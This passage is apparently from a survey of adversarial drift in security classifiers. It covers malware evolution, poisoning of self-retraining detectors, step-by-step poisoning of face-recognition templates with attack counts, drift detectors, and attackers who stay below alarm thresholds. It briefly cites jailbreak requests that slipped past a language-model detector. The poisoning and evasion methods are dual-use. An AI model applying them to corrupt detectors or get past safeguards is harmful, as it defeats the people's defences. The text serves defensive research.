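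The effect did not appear in every setting, and the attack changed only lists of features and did not produce working programs. A second attack method never succeeded, but only because rounding to valid values removed most of its changes.

### What changes in malware

The Android study calls the year-to-year change natural, although malware authors spent those years trying to evade scanners. An analyst has to examine the programs themselves to separate this evasion from other changes. Much malware is packed, meaning that a tool has compressed or encrypted the program and attached a routine that restores it when it runs. Encrypting the same program with a new key produces different bytes. Packing is thus a manipulation function, and an analyst can often reverse it to recover something close to the original x.

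Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, examined more than 3,500 unpacked samples from three families of Windows malware, spanning over five years. A family is a group of programs that share characteristics such as part of their code. They used pairs of successive instructions as features. The similarity of later samples to an early one did not decline. Training on newer instead of older samples changed the accuracy of three classifiers at telling malware from benign files by less than half a percentage point. The accuracy of a fourth, a nearest-neighbour method, fell from 71% to 45%. Singh and colleagues conclude that in these families the protective layer and the malicious code evolve separately, and that the malicious code changes little.

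The five years of data support this less strongly than one might expect. In the Agent family, about four fifths of the samples have one of three timestamps, all from the last days of December 2008. Many of these samples are probably repeatedly packed copies of a few programs, and such copies would look stable even if the rest of the family had changed. The paper does not extend its conclusion to most malware.

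Malware as a whole drifts when the mix of families changes, even if each family stays the same, just as e-mail drifts when its mix of topics changes. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for changes both in the mix and within families, using Android programs from 2014 to 2018. Their dataset extends the one from *TESSERACT*, and they kept its time-ordered evaluation, training on the first six months and testing on each later month.

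To find the source of the drift, they compared this classifier with two others whose training data also included programs from the test month. One was also trained on half of that month's malware and benign programs, the other on half of its malware only. These two performed almost equally well, so changes in benign programs hardly mattered. The gap between them and the original classifier came mostly from two malware families. Dnotua was absent from the first six months, and adding samples of it to the training data improved detection considerably. Airpush was present from the start but changed, and a classifier trained on its early samples recognized only 51% of later ones. The same test gave 100% for Revmob, a family that hardly changed.

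Chow and colleagues attributed the drop in performance to both a new family and a changing one, whereas Singh and colleagues looked only within families. The two results are compatible, especially as they concern different operating systems and features. But Chow and colleagues analysed only the five largest of 177 families, and a family may seem to appear suddenly because of how the data was collected. The arrival of a new family also doesn't show whether its author wrote it to evade detectors.

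### When evasion turns into poisoning

An old classifier can miss most samples of a family like Dnotua. The natural remedy is to retrain it, but the effect depends on who labels the new samples. In the example with a detection rate of 63%, the classifier misses 370 of every 1,000 malicious samples, 90 unmanipulated and 280 from attacks. If people find and label these missed samples, they are the examples needed to train the next classifier.

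If the classifier supplies the labels, all 370 enter the next training set as legitimate. If the set also contains 1,000 legitimate samples, all labelled correctly, then 27% of the data labelled L are malicious, and about three quarters of those are attack samples. The attacker only wanted to get past f_t, but has also poisoned the training data for f_{t+1}. Self-labelling can still work while the classifier misses few malicious samples. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found that the share of harmful requests to language models that a fixed detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels largely prevented this rise, on the assumption that attackers did not target the detector.

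An attacker who targets the retraining can plan a series of samples. The 2014 poisoning experiment involved no such planning, because copies of the intrusions' features were put straight into the training data. A detector that learns only from traffic it accepts would reject such packets, so the attacker would have to approach the target in steps.

Suppose the detector stores the average c of n samples and accepts a new sample x if it lies within a distance r of c. After accepting x, it moves the average by (x − c)/n. The attacker places each sample at distance r in the direction of his target, so each one moves the average by r/n. Covering a distance D takes

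n × D/r samples

if n stays fixed, which means that old data gradually lose their weight. If the detector keeps all past samples at equal weight, n grows and the steps get shorter. The attacker then needs about

n × (e^(D/r) − 1) samples.

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) applies these results from research on online anomaly detection to face recognition. Its printed formulas have the similarity threshold for updates in place of r, apparently by mistake. The table gives the number of attack samples for n = 10.

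| Distance to the target | n fixed | n grows |
|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 17 |
| 2r | 20 | 64 |
| 3r | 30 | 191 |

The detector that is harder to poison is also slower to follow benign drift. If normal data move once to a new place within reach and stay there, the detector closes 88% of the gap in 20 updates when n is fixed at 10, but only 67% when n grows. A designer who chooses the window only for benign drift will therefore tend to choose the setting that is easier to poison.

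These counts assume that only attack samples arrive. On a network, normal traffic pulls the average back. If the attacker supplies a share q of the accepted samples and the rest stay around the original average, the average of a detector with fixed n settles about r × q/(1 − q) from where it started. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can shift it by only 0.11r, however long he continues. An attacker with half can shift it by r, at which point normal traffic begins to fall outside the accepted region and stops pulling the average back. Few attackers control half of a busy server's traffic, but someone attacking a biometric account may supply every sample between two visits by its owner.

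### Poisoned templates

A biometric system that replaces or extends its templates with accepted samples is therefore a convenient target. The 2012 paper tested the attack on face images of 40 people, using each person as the attacker against each of the others, for a total of 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. The template was the average of ten images. The attacker presented a sequence of artificial faces, each a little closer to his own, until the system accepted his real face under the victim's name.

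With n fixed, the system's acceptance rate for the attacker's own face rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five samples, and to close to 50% for most victims after ten. The rate at which the system rejected the victims barely changed after five samples, but after ten it was considerably higher for most of them. With growing n, the attack was slower, as the formula predicts, but still effective. The simulated attacker knew the system and the template perfectly, and the victim never logged in during the attack.

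The update threshold gave little protection, even though Biggio and colleagues set it so high that no impostor in the tuning data reached it. The attacker's samples passed because he had designed them to. The threshold was also so strict that most people's templates never changed in normal use, so the system hardly adapted to its real users. The later paper *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reports successful attacks with several templates per person, other matching methods and more realistic assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

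The 2012 system used a face recognition method that neural networks have since replaced. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, repeated the test with three such networks and 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. Their attacker has one photograph of the victim and does not know the stored template. He wears glasses with a coloured frame. An algorithm calculates the frame's pattern so that the network's output falls partway between its outputs for his face and the victim's. He changes the frame from one visit to the next. The system starts with ten images and adds every sample it accepts.

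The next table gives the results for a network called FaceNet. An attack counts as successful if the system accepts more than half of the attacker's images without the glasses.

| How the system compares a new image | After 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the template | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With the average, recent samples weighted more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the nearest stored image | 40% | 93% | 95% |
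| With the nearest, recent samples weighted more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

Giving more weight to recent samples helps a system recognize an ageing face, but here it also raised the attacker's success rate after three samples from 9% to 55%. Comparison with the nearest stored image was even more vulnerable, since a single poisoned image can be enough to let the attacker into the account. The system never discarded old images, so it still recognized the victim about as well as before, and he would have no reason to suspect anything or enrol again.

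These success rates require the attacker to know the network. When the attacker designed the glasses using a different network, about 15% of attacks succeeded within ten samples. The experiment also added the glasses to photographs digitally, and real frames in front of a camera might work less well.

Lovisotto and colleagues propose detecting poisoning from the angle between successive template updates. The angle is small during an attack because every poisoned sample moves the template towards the attacker. By the second poisoned sample, the test had detected over 99% of attacks. But when the threshold was set so that the test missed poisoned updates and flagged legitimate ones at the same rate, that rate was 5% to 8%, depending on the network. It was 11% to 15% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses, which also shift every image in the same direction. The poisoned sequences in this test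 came from the original attack, which takes the most direct route possible. An attacker who knew about the defence could vary the direction of the updates, but would need more visits.

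## Telling attacks from benign drift in operation

The angle test of Lovisotto and colleagues looks for one known attack. Operators usually have only the inputs, the classifier's labels and, some time later, correct labels for a few inputs. The inputs show whether p_t(X) has changed, and the correct labels show whether the error rate or p_t(Y|X) has. Neither shows what would have arrived under a different classifier, which the definition of adversarial drift depends on. Operators therefore start with a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when the stream changes, and then look for indirect evidence of the cause.

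### An error-rate detector

One old design, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up errors in excess of the usual rate. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, write it as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p_0 − δ),

where e_t is 1 if the classifier got sample t wrong and 0 if it got it right, p_0 is the usual error rate and δ is a small tolerance. The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold λ.

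Suppose a filter normally detects 95% of spam, and the operator runs the detector on confirmed spam only. Then p_0 is 0.05, and with δ = 0.01 and λ = 25 the procedure is:

1. Start with S = 0.
2. After each spam message that the filter catches, subtract 0.06, but never go below zero.
3. After each one that it misses, add 0.94.
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches 25.

In normal operation, S falls by 0.01 per message on average and stays near zero. If detection drops to 63%, S rises by 0.31 per message and reaches 25 after about 81 spam messages.

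The detector raises an alarm after 81 messages whether spammers have disguised "free" or merely started selling something else, because it receives only a record of whether each classification was right or wrong. It also can't separate real from virtual drift. If a kind of message that the filter has always been prone to misclassify becomes more common, the error rate rises even though the correct labels haven't changed.

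### An input-distribution detector

The second common design needs no correct labels:

1. Keep a reference window of old messages and a window of recent ones.
2. Mark each message "old" or "recent".
3. Train an auxiliary classifier to guess the mark from the words.
4. Test it on messages held back from training, and raise an alarm if it does clearly better than guessing.

With windows of equal size, the best possible accuracy is ½ + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of features. For the January and July mail in the earlier two-word example, d is 0.16, so the best accuracy is 58%. On 2,000 held-back messages, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about one percentage point, so 58% would be a clear alarm.

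The main clue in that example is that messages containing "free" but not "meeting" are rarer in July. Evasion and a change of products would both have this effect. The detector also misses changes in the labels when the words stay the same, as when a recipient becomes a shop's customer.

### Real, virtual and incomparable drift

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, combines the two kinds of evidence. Let Z be the window, old or recent, from which a sample comes. Then

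I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right measures how well the features reveal the window. The second measures how much the label adds once the features are known, and it is zero if p(Y|X) has not changed, however far p(X) has moved. To estimate the terms, Oda trains two classifiers to guess the window, one from X alone and one from X and Y, and measures how much better the second one does.

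The total for the January and July mail is 0.022, with 0.016 from the words and 0.006 from the labels. Two windows with nothing in common would score ln 2, or 0.69. The drift is partly real, since the share of spam among messages with neither word rose from 39% to 49%.

Because the total can't exceed ln 2, when the first term is close to that limit, the second must be small whether or not p(Y|X) has changed. Oda's monitor labels such windows incomparable and recommends collecting new data. Otherwise it reports real drift if the second term is large enough, and virtual drift if only the first is.

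Oda tested the monitor on four types of artificial stream, two with real drift, one with virtual drift and one with no drift. Each type had ten runs, and each stream had 20,000 samples. The drifting streams changed at the midpoint. The table compares the monitor with three established detectors at their default settings. Page-Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM, ADWIN compares average error rates in two parts of an adjustable window, and D3 is an input-distribution detector like the one above.

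| Detector | Monitors | False alarms | Missed drifts | Delay in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% for one type of real drift | 56–5,320 |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All real drifts | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | Inputs and labels | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The error detectors also raised alarms under virtual drift, when the correct labelling had not changed. Oda's monitor identified the type of drift correctly every time, though 40 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The monitor is slow to detect sharp changes, and it needs prompt labels. When labels came 1,000 samples late, it detected real drift 1,000 samples later, but it detected virtual drift as quickly as before.

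Identifying the type of drift still does not identify its cause. When spammers disguise the word "free", p(Y|X) changes because more of the messages without the word are now spam. A new spam product can cause the same change. The monitor would correctly report real drift in both cases. Oda did not model an attacker.

### The choice of window

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection of this kind is ill-posed. A detector needs the distributions at two moments but can only compare averages over stretches of data, so its result depends on where it cuts the stream. In one of their examples, the mean of a variable rises in steps from 0 to 10. If the detector cuts the stream in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5. If it cuts near the end, the second average is close to the final mean, but the first is still far from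 the initial mean. Choosing the right cut requires knowing the course of the drift.

An operator can rarely check whether an alarm was right, because real data streams come without a record of when they changed. Researchers often take better accuracy after an alarm as proof that it was right. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because a detector that raises many alarms causes frequent retraining on recent data, which tends to improve accuracy whether or not the alarms were right.

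In a comparison of methods on 11 streams of real or partly real data, an adaptive random forest, which contains drift detectors and replaces trees that perform badly, had the best median rank. But it could learn after every sample, while an ordinary random forest without a detector was retrained only at intervals. When both followed the same schedule, the ordinary forest, retrained on all past data, was more accurate on 8 of the 11 streams.

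This is good evidence against using a detector only to decide when to retrain. It matters less to an operator who wants to know whether a filter is failing, because the operator can check that with a random sample of correct labels, without locating a drift. The experiments also included no simulated attacker, and keeping all past data is riskier when some of it may be poisoned.

### Classifiers that hide drift

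A classifier can adapt so quickly that an error-rate detector doesn't gather enough evidence to raise an alarm. In the CUSUM example, the alarm takes 81 spam messages to trigger. If the filter relearns within 50, S rises to about 15 and then falls, so the operator is never alerted to the change.

Minato and colleagues measured this effect on 1,080 simulated financial streams, each with one drift. A Page-Hinkley detector found 932 of the drifts when it monitored a single decision tree without drift adaptation, but none when it monitored an adaptive random forest. In a related experiment on artificial data, the forest's existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors by continuing to learn, without being replaced.

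Larger drifts can be harder to detect than moderate ones. With a CUSUM threshold of 25, the detection rate was zero when the error rate jumped by less than 0.11 and about 92% for a jump of 0.33. It was only 4% for a jump of 0.50, because the adaptive forest recovered fastest from the largest jump. ADWIN largely avoids this problem because it compares averages and does not need a long run of errors. It detected 1,063 of the 1,080 financial drifts with the adaptive forest. Switching off adaptation also restores detection, but it left accuracy about 24 points lower after the largest jump.

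On noisier data, the adaptive forest had the opposite problem and triggered too many alarms. In one stream of INSECTS, a benchmark of real data, its Page-Hinkley detector raised 86 alarms for one change, compared with 7 for the single tree. The forest kept replacing trees unnecessarily, and the errors each new tree made at first set off more alarms.

Fast adaptation is useful if the labels are correct, but it can hide from the operator that someone has attacked and may try again. The experiments assume that every correct label arrives before the next prediction, which few security systems can provide, and they mostly cover abrupt drift.

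### Attackers who avoid the alarm

Every detector misses some changes. Some of these are harmless, such as a weekly cycle that doesn't show up when a detector compares seven-day windows. But an attacker can try to make only changes that the detector misses. Sethi and Kantardzic tested a detector that counts the samples a classifier is uncertain about. Their simulated attackers avoided such samples, and the detector missed the attack in all four single-attack streams.

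If the detector's reference stays fixed and its tolerance is 0.01, an attacker who stays unnoticed can raise the error rate by no more than one percentage point in total. But if the operator renews the reference every month, a rise of one point a month can go unnoticed and add up to twelve points in a year. Comparing against an old reference would reveal the rise, but it would also pick up a year of benign drift.

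An attacker who can add samples to the stream can also interfere with the detector. Unusual samples can trigger a false alarm, leading the operator to replace a good classifier or waste a labelling budget. Samples that resemble old data can hide a real change. A robust detector counters this by giving little weight to samples that fit badly with the rest, but the first messages on a new legitimate topic also fit badly. A detector that ignores the most unusual 5% of samples withstands an attacker who controls 5% of the stream, but it also misses a new topic of that size.

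### A hidden second classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic look for a sign that attackers have more trouble avoiding. An attacker learns about a classifier from its answers, so they add a second classifier that never gives any:

1. Rank the features by how well each separates the two classes, and deal them out alternately into two sets.
2. Train the deployed classifier on one set and the hidden classifier on the other.
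3. Keep a running average of how often the two disagree.
4. If it moves more than three standard deviations from its value in cross-validation, ask people to label the next few hundred samples.
5. If accuracy on these samples has dropped significantly, retrain both classifiers.

The designer should hold some features back from the deployed classifier. Suppose, for example, that legitimate samples have the features (1,1) and malicious ones (0,0). If the classifier checks both features, an attacker eventually learns to send (1,1), and no retraining on these features can then separate the classes. If it checks only the first, he has no reason to prefer (1,1) to (1,0), since both pass. Whenever he sends (1,0), the designer can detect the attack from the second feature.

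Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers who probe the deployed classifier and then send samples that it accepts. The table shows the results for a dataset of phishing and harmless web pages. In the last column, the attacker returns after each repair.

| Method | Samples labelled | Accuracy, one attack | Accuracy, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | 68.9% | 50.7% |
| Count of uncertain samples | 0–2% | 68.5% | 62.4% |
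| Hidden classifier | 2.5–5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Error rate, all labels known | 100% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

The disagreements also help in choosing which samples to label when only a few can be labelled. In an artificial stream with 5% malicious samples, the operator could label 25 samples after the alarm. Choosing them at random gave a training set with 4% malicious samples and an F1 score of 0.66 over the stream. Choosing up to half of them from the disagreements raised these figures to 48% and 0.84. Selecting flagged flows had worked worse than random sampling in the device laboratory, but here the operator still chooses the remaining samples at random.

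The method reduces accuracy somewhat because the deployed classifier uses only half the features. On the phishing data, a classifier using every feature reached 96.3%, while one using the worse of two halves reached 92.1%. On a spam dataset with 499 features, the figures were 96.2% and 95.9%. Accuracy was slightly better in most tests when the designer reassigned the features between the halves after each attack, but this undermines the secrecy of the hidden features, since a patient attacker could combine what he learns over several rounds.

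In all these streams, the legitimate samples never drifted, and the malicious ones changed only through attacks. The results therefore show that disagreement detects such attacks with few labels, but not how often benign drift would trigger the same alarm.

### A case with two detection rates

In an invented example, the deployed classifier's detection rate falls from 95% to 63%, while the hidden one's falls from 94% to 84%. These figures match the earlier example, in which drift lowers detection of unmanipulated samples to 85%, attackers manipulate 40% of malicious samples, and the deployed classifier catches 30% of the manipulated ones. Drift lowers the hidden classifier's detection rate, but the attack does not.

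The next table shows the number of disagreements between the two classifiers if they err independently within each group of samples. The middle column shows benign drift alone, with detection rates of 85% and 84%.

| Per 1,000 malicious samples | Before | Benign drift | Drift and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hidden classifier detects | 47 | 126 | 311 |
| Only the deployed classifier detects | 57 | 136 | 101 |
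| All disagreements | 104 | 262 | 412 |

Benign drift more than doubles how often the hidden and deployed classifiers disagree, so an alarm based on the total number of disagreements would go off under both drift and attack. Comparing the number of samples that only the hidden classifier catches with the number that only the deployed one catches is more informative. The two counts stay nearly equal under benign drift, but under attack the first is three times the second. With 200 confirmed malicious samples, the 21-point gap between the two detection rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

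When the deployed classifier deteriorates alone, an attack on it is a good explanation, but benign drift can also affect one classifier's features more than the other's. Certificate changes by servers in the TLS archive mainly altered the sizes of two packets in each flow. If only the deployed classifier used those two sizes as features, the other would not deteriorate with it.

The absence of a gap is even less informative, because attacks can transfer, so that a manipulation aimed at one classifier also defeats another. If the hidden classifier caught only 50% of the manipulated samples, its overall detection rate would be 0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 70%, and the gap would shrink to 7 points. If it caught 30%, like the deployed one, the gap would almost vanish and the attack would look like benign drift. Using separate features for the two classifiers makes transfer harder but can't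 prevent it, since a spammer who puts his text into a picture removes the words from both feature sets.

A large gap is stronger evidence for an attack than its absence is against one. Suppose attacks cause 20% of serious drops in detection, and a large gap appears in half of all attacks but only 5% of benign drifts. By Bayes' rule, a large gap then raises the probability of an attack from 20% to 71%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 12%.

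### Testing the classifier's influence

An operator who can run experiments can test whether the classifier is causing the drift. Suppose a mail provider divides its users at random into two groups and checks for the word "free" in only one of them. With the figures from the earlier example, the share of spam containing the word would fall to 25% where the filter checks for it and to 35% where it doesn't. The provider could measure this 10-point response to the filter with a standard error of about 2 points, given 1,000 spam messages in each group.

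The test fails if spammers send the same text to everyone, because they would then disguise "free" in both groups and the comparison would show no difference even though they had responded to the filter. It works better when senders can tailor their messages to the filter they meet. The test also leaves half the users with a weaker filter while it runs. Even a clear difference between the groups would not reveal the senders' motives.

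### Choosing a response

Since the cause often stays uncertain, the operator has to consider what each response costs if the guess is wrong.

| Response | When it helps | Cost if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new data | Real drift or a new attack, with correct labels | Wasted labels, or a poisoned classifier if the labels are false |
| Block unfamiliar samples | A running attack | Lost legitimate messages |
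| Change the features | An attack that imitates legitimate samples on the current ones | A costly redesign that simple retraining would have made unnecessary |
| Keep suspect samples out of training | Poisoning | A classifier that never learns about benign change |

If people supply the labels, retraining is usually the safest choice. In one of Oda's streams with real drift, it raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. Under virtual drift, it used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Wasting money on an unnecessary retraining is a smaller risk than skipping one that is needed, which can ruin the classifier. Retraining is riskier when the classifier labels its own training data, because attacks that evade it can then enter the training set with the wrong labels and poison it.

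Blocking a group of unfamiliar messages requires much more confidence that they are spam than keeping them out of the training data until someone has labelled a random sample. If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, blocking is worthwhile only if the probability that the messages are spam exceeds 10/11, or 91%. Keeping them out of the training data only delays learning, since the recipients still get their mail.

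### Anticipating attacks or reacting to them

The argument for anticipating attacks is that they do damage before anyone can repair the system. In the 2014 poisoning experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the safer setting only slightly reduced the intrusion detector's accuracy in normal use. A designer who waited for a real attack would have discovered the need for that setting only after intruders had got in.

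Sethi and Kantardzic argue that the usual measures taken before an attack only delay the first successful one and don't help afterwards. A classifier that uses every informative feature is harder to evade, but a persistent attacker who does evade it learns to imitate legitimate samples completely. They would accept a classifier that is slightly easier to evade if attacks on it remain detectable. Their own method still requires the designer to set aside the hidden features before anyone attacks.

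Online learning theory supports reacting to attacks without forecasting them, under certain conditions. Suppose an operator has eight possible defences, loses at most 1 per round, and can work out after each round what every defence would have lost. The earlier regret bound, √(T ln N / 2), then limits the expected extra loss over 1,000 rounds, compared with the best single defence, to about 32, or 0.03 per round.

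Over 10 rounds the same bound allows an excess loss of 3.2, about a third of the maximum, so reacting is a poor strategy when attacks are few and each one is serious. The guarantee also covers only the eight defences on the list, and low regret is less meaningful against an attacker who adapts. A spam filter can learn from the thousands of small attacks it faces, but the first successful attack on a biometric system that guards a bank account may do too much damage, so testing the system with fake fingerprints beforehand is worth the expense.
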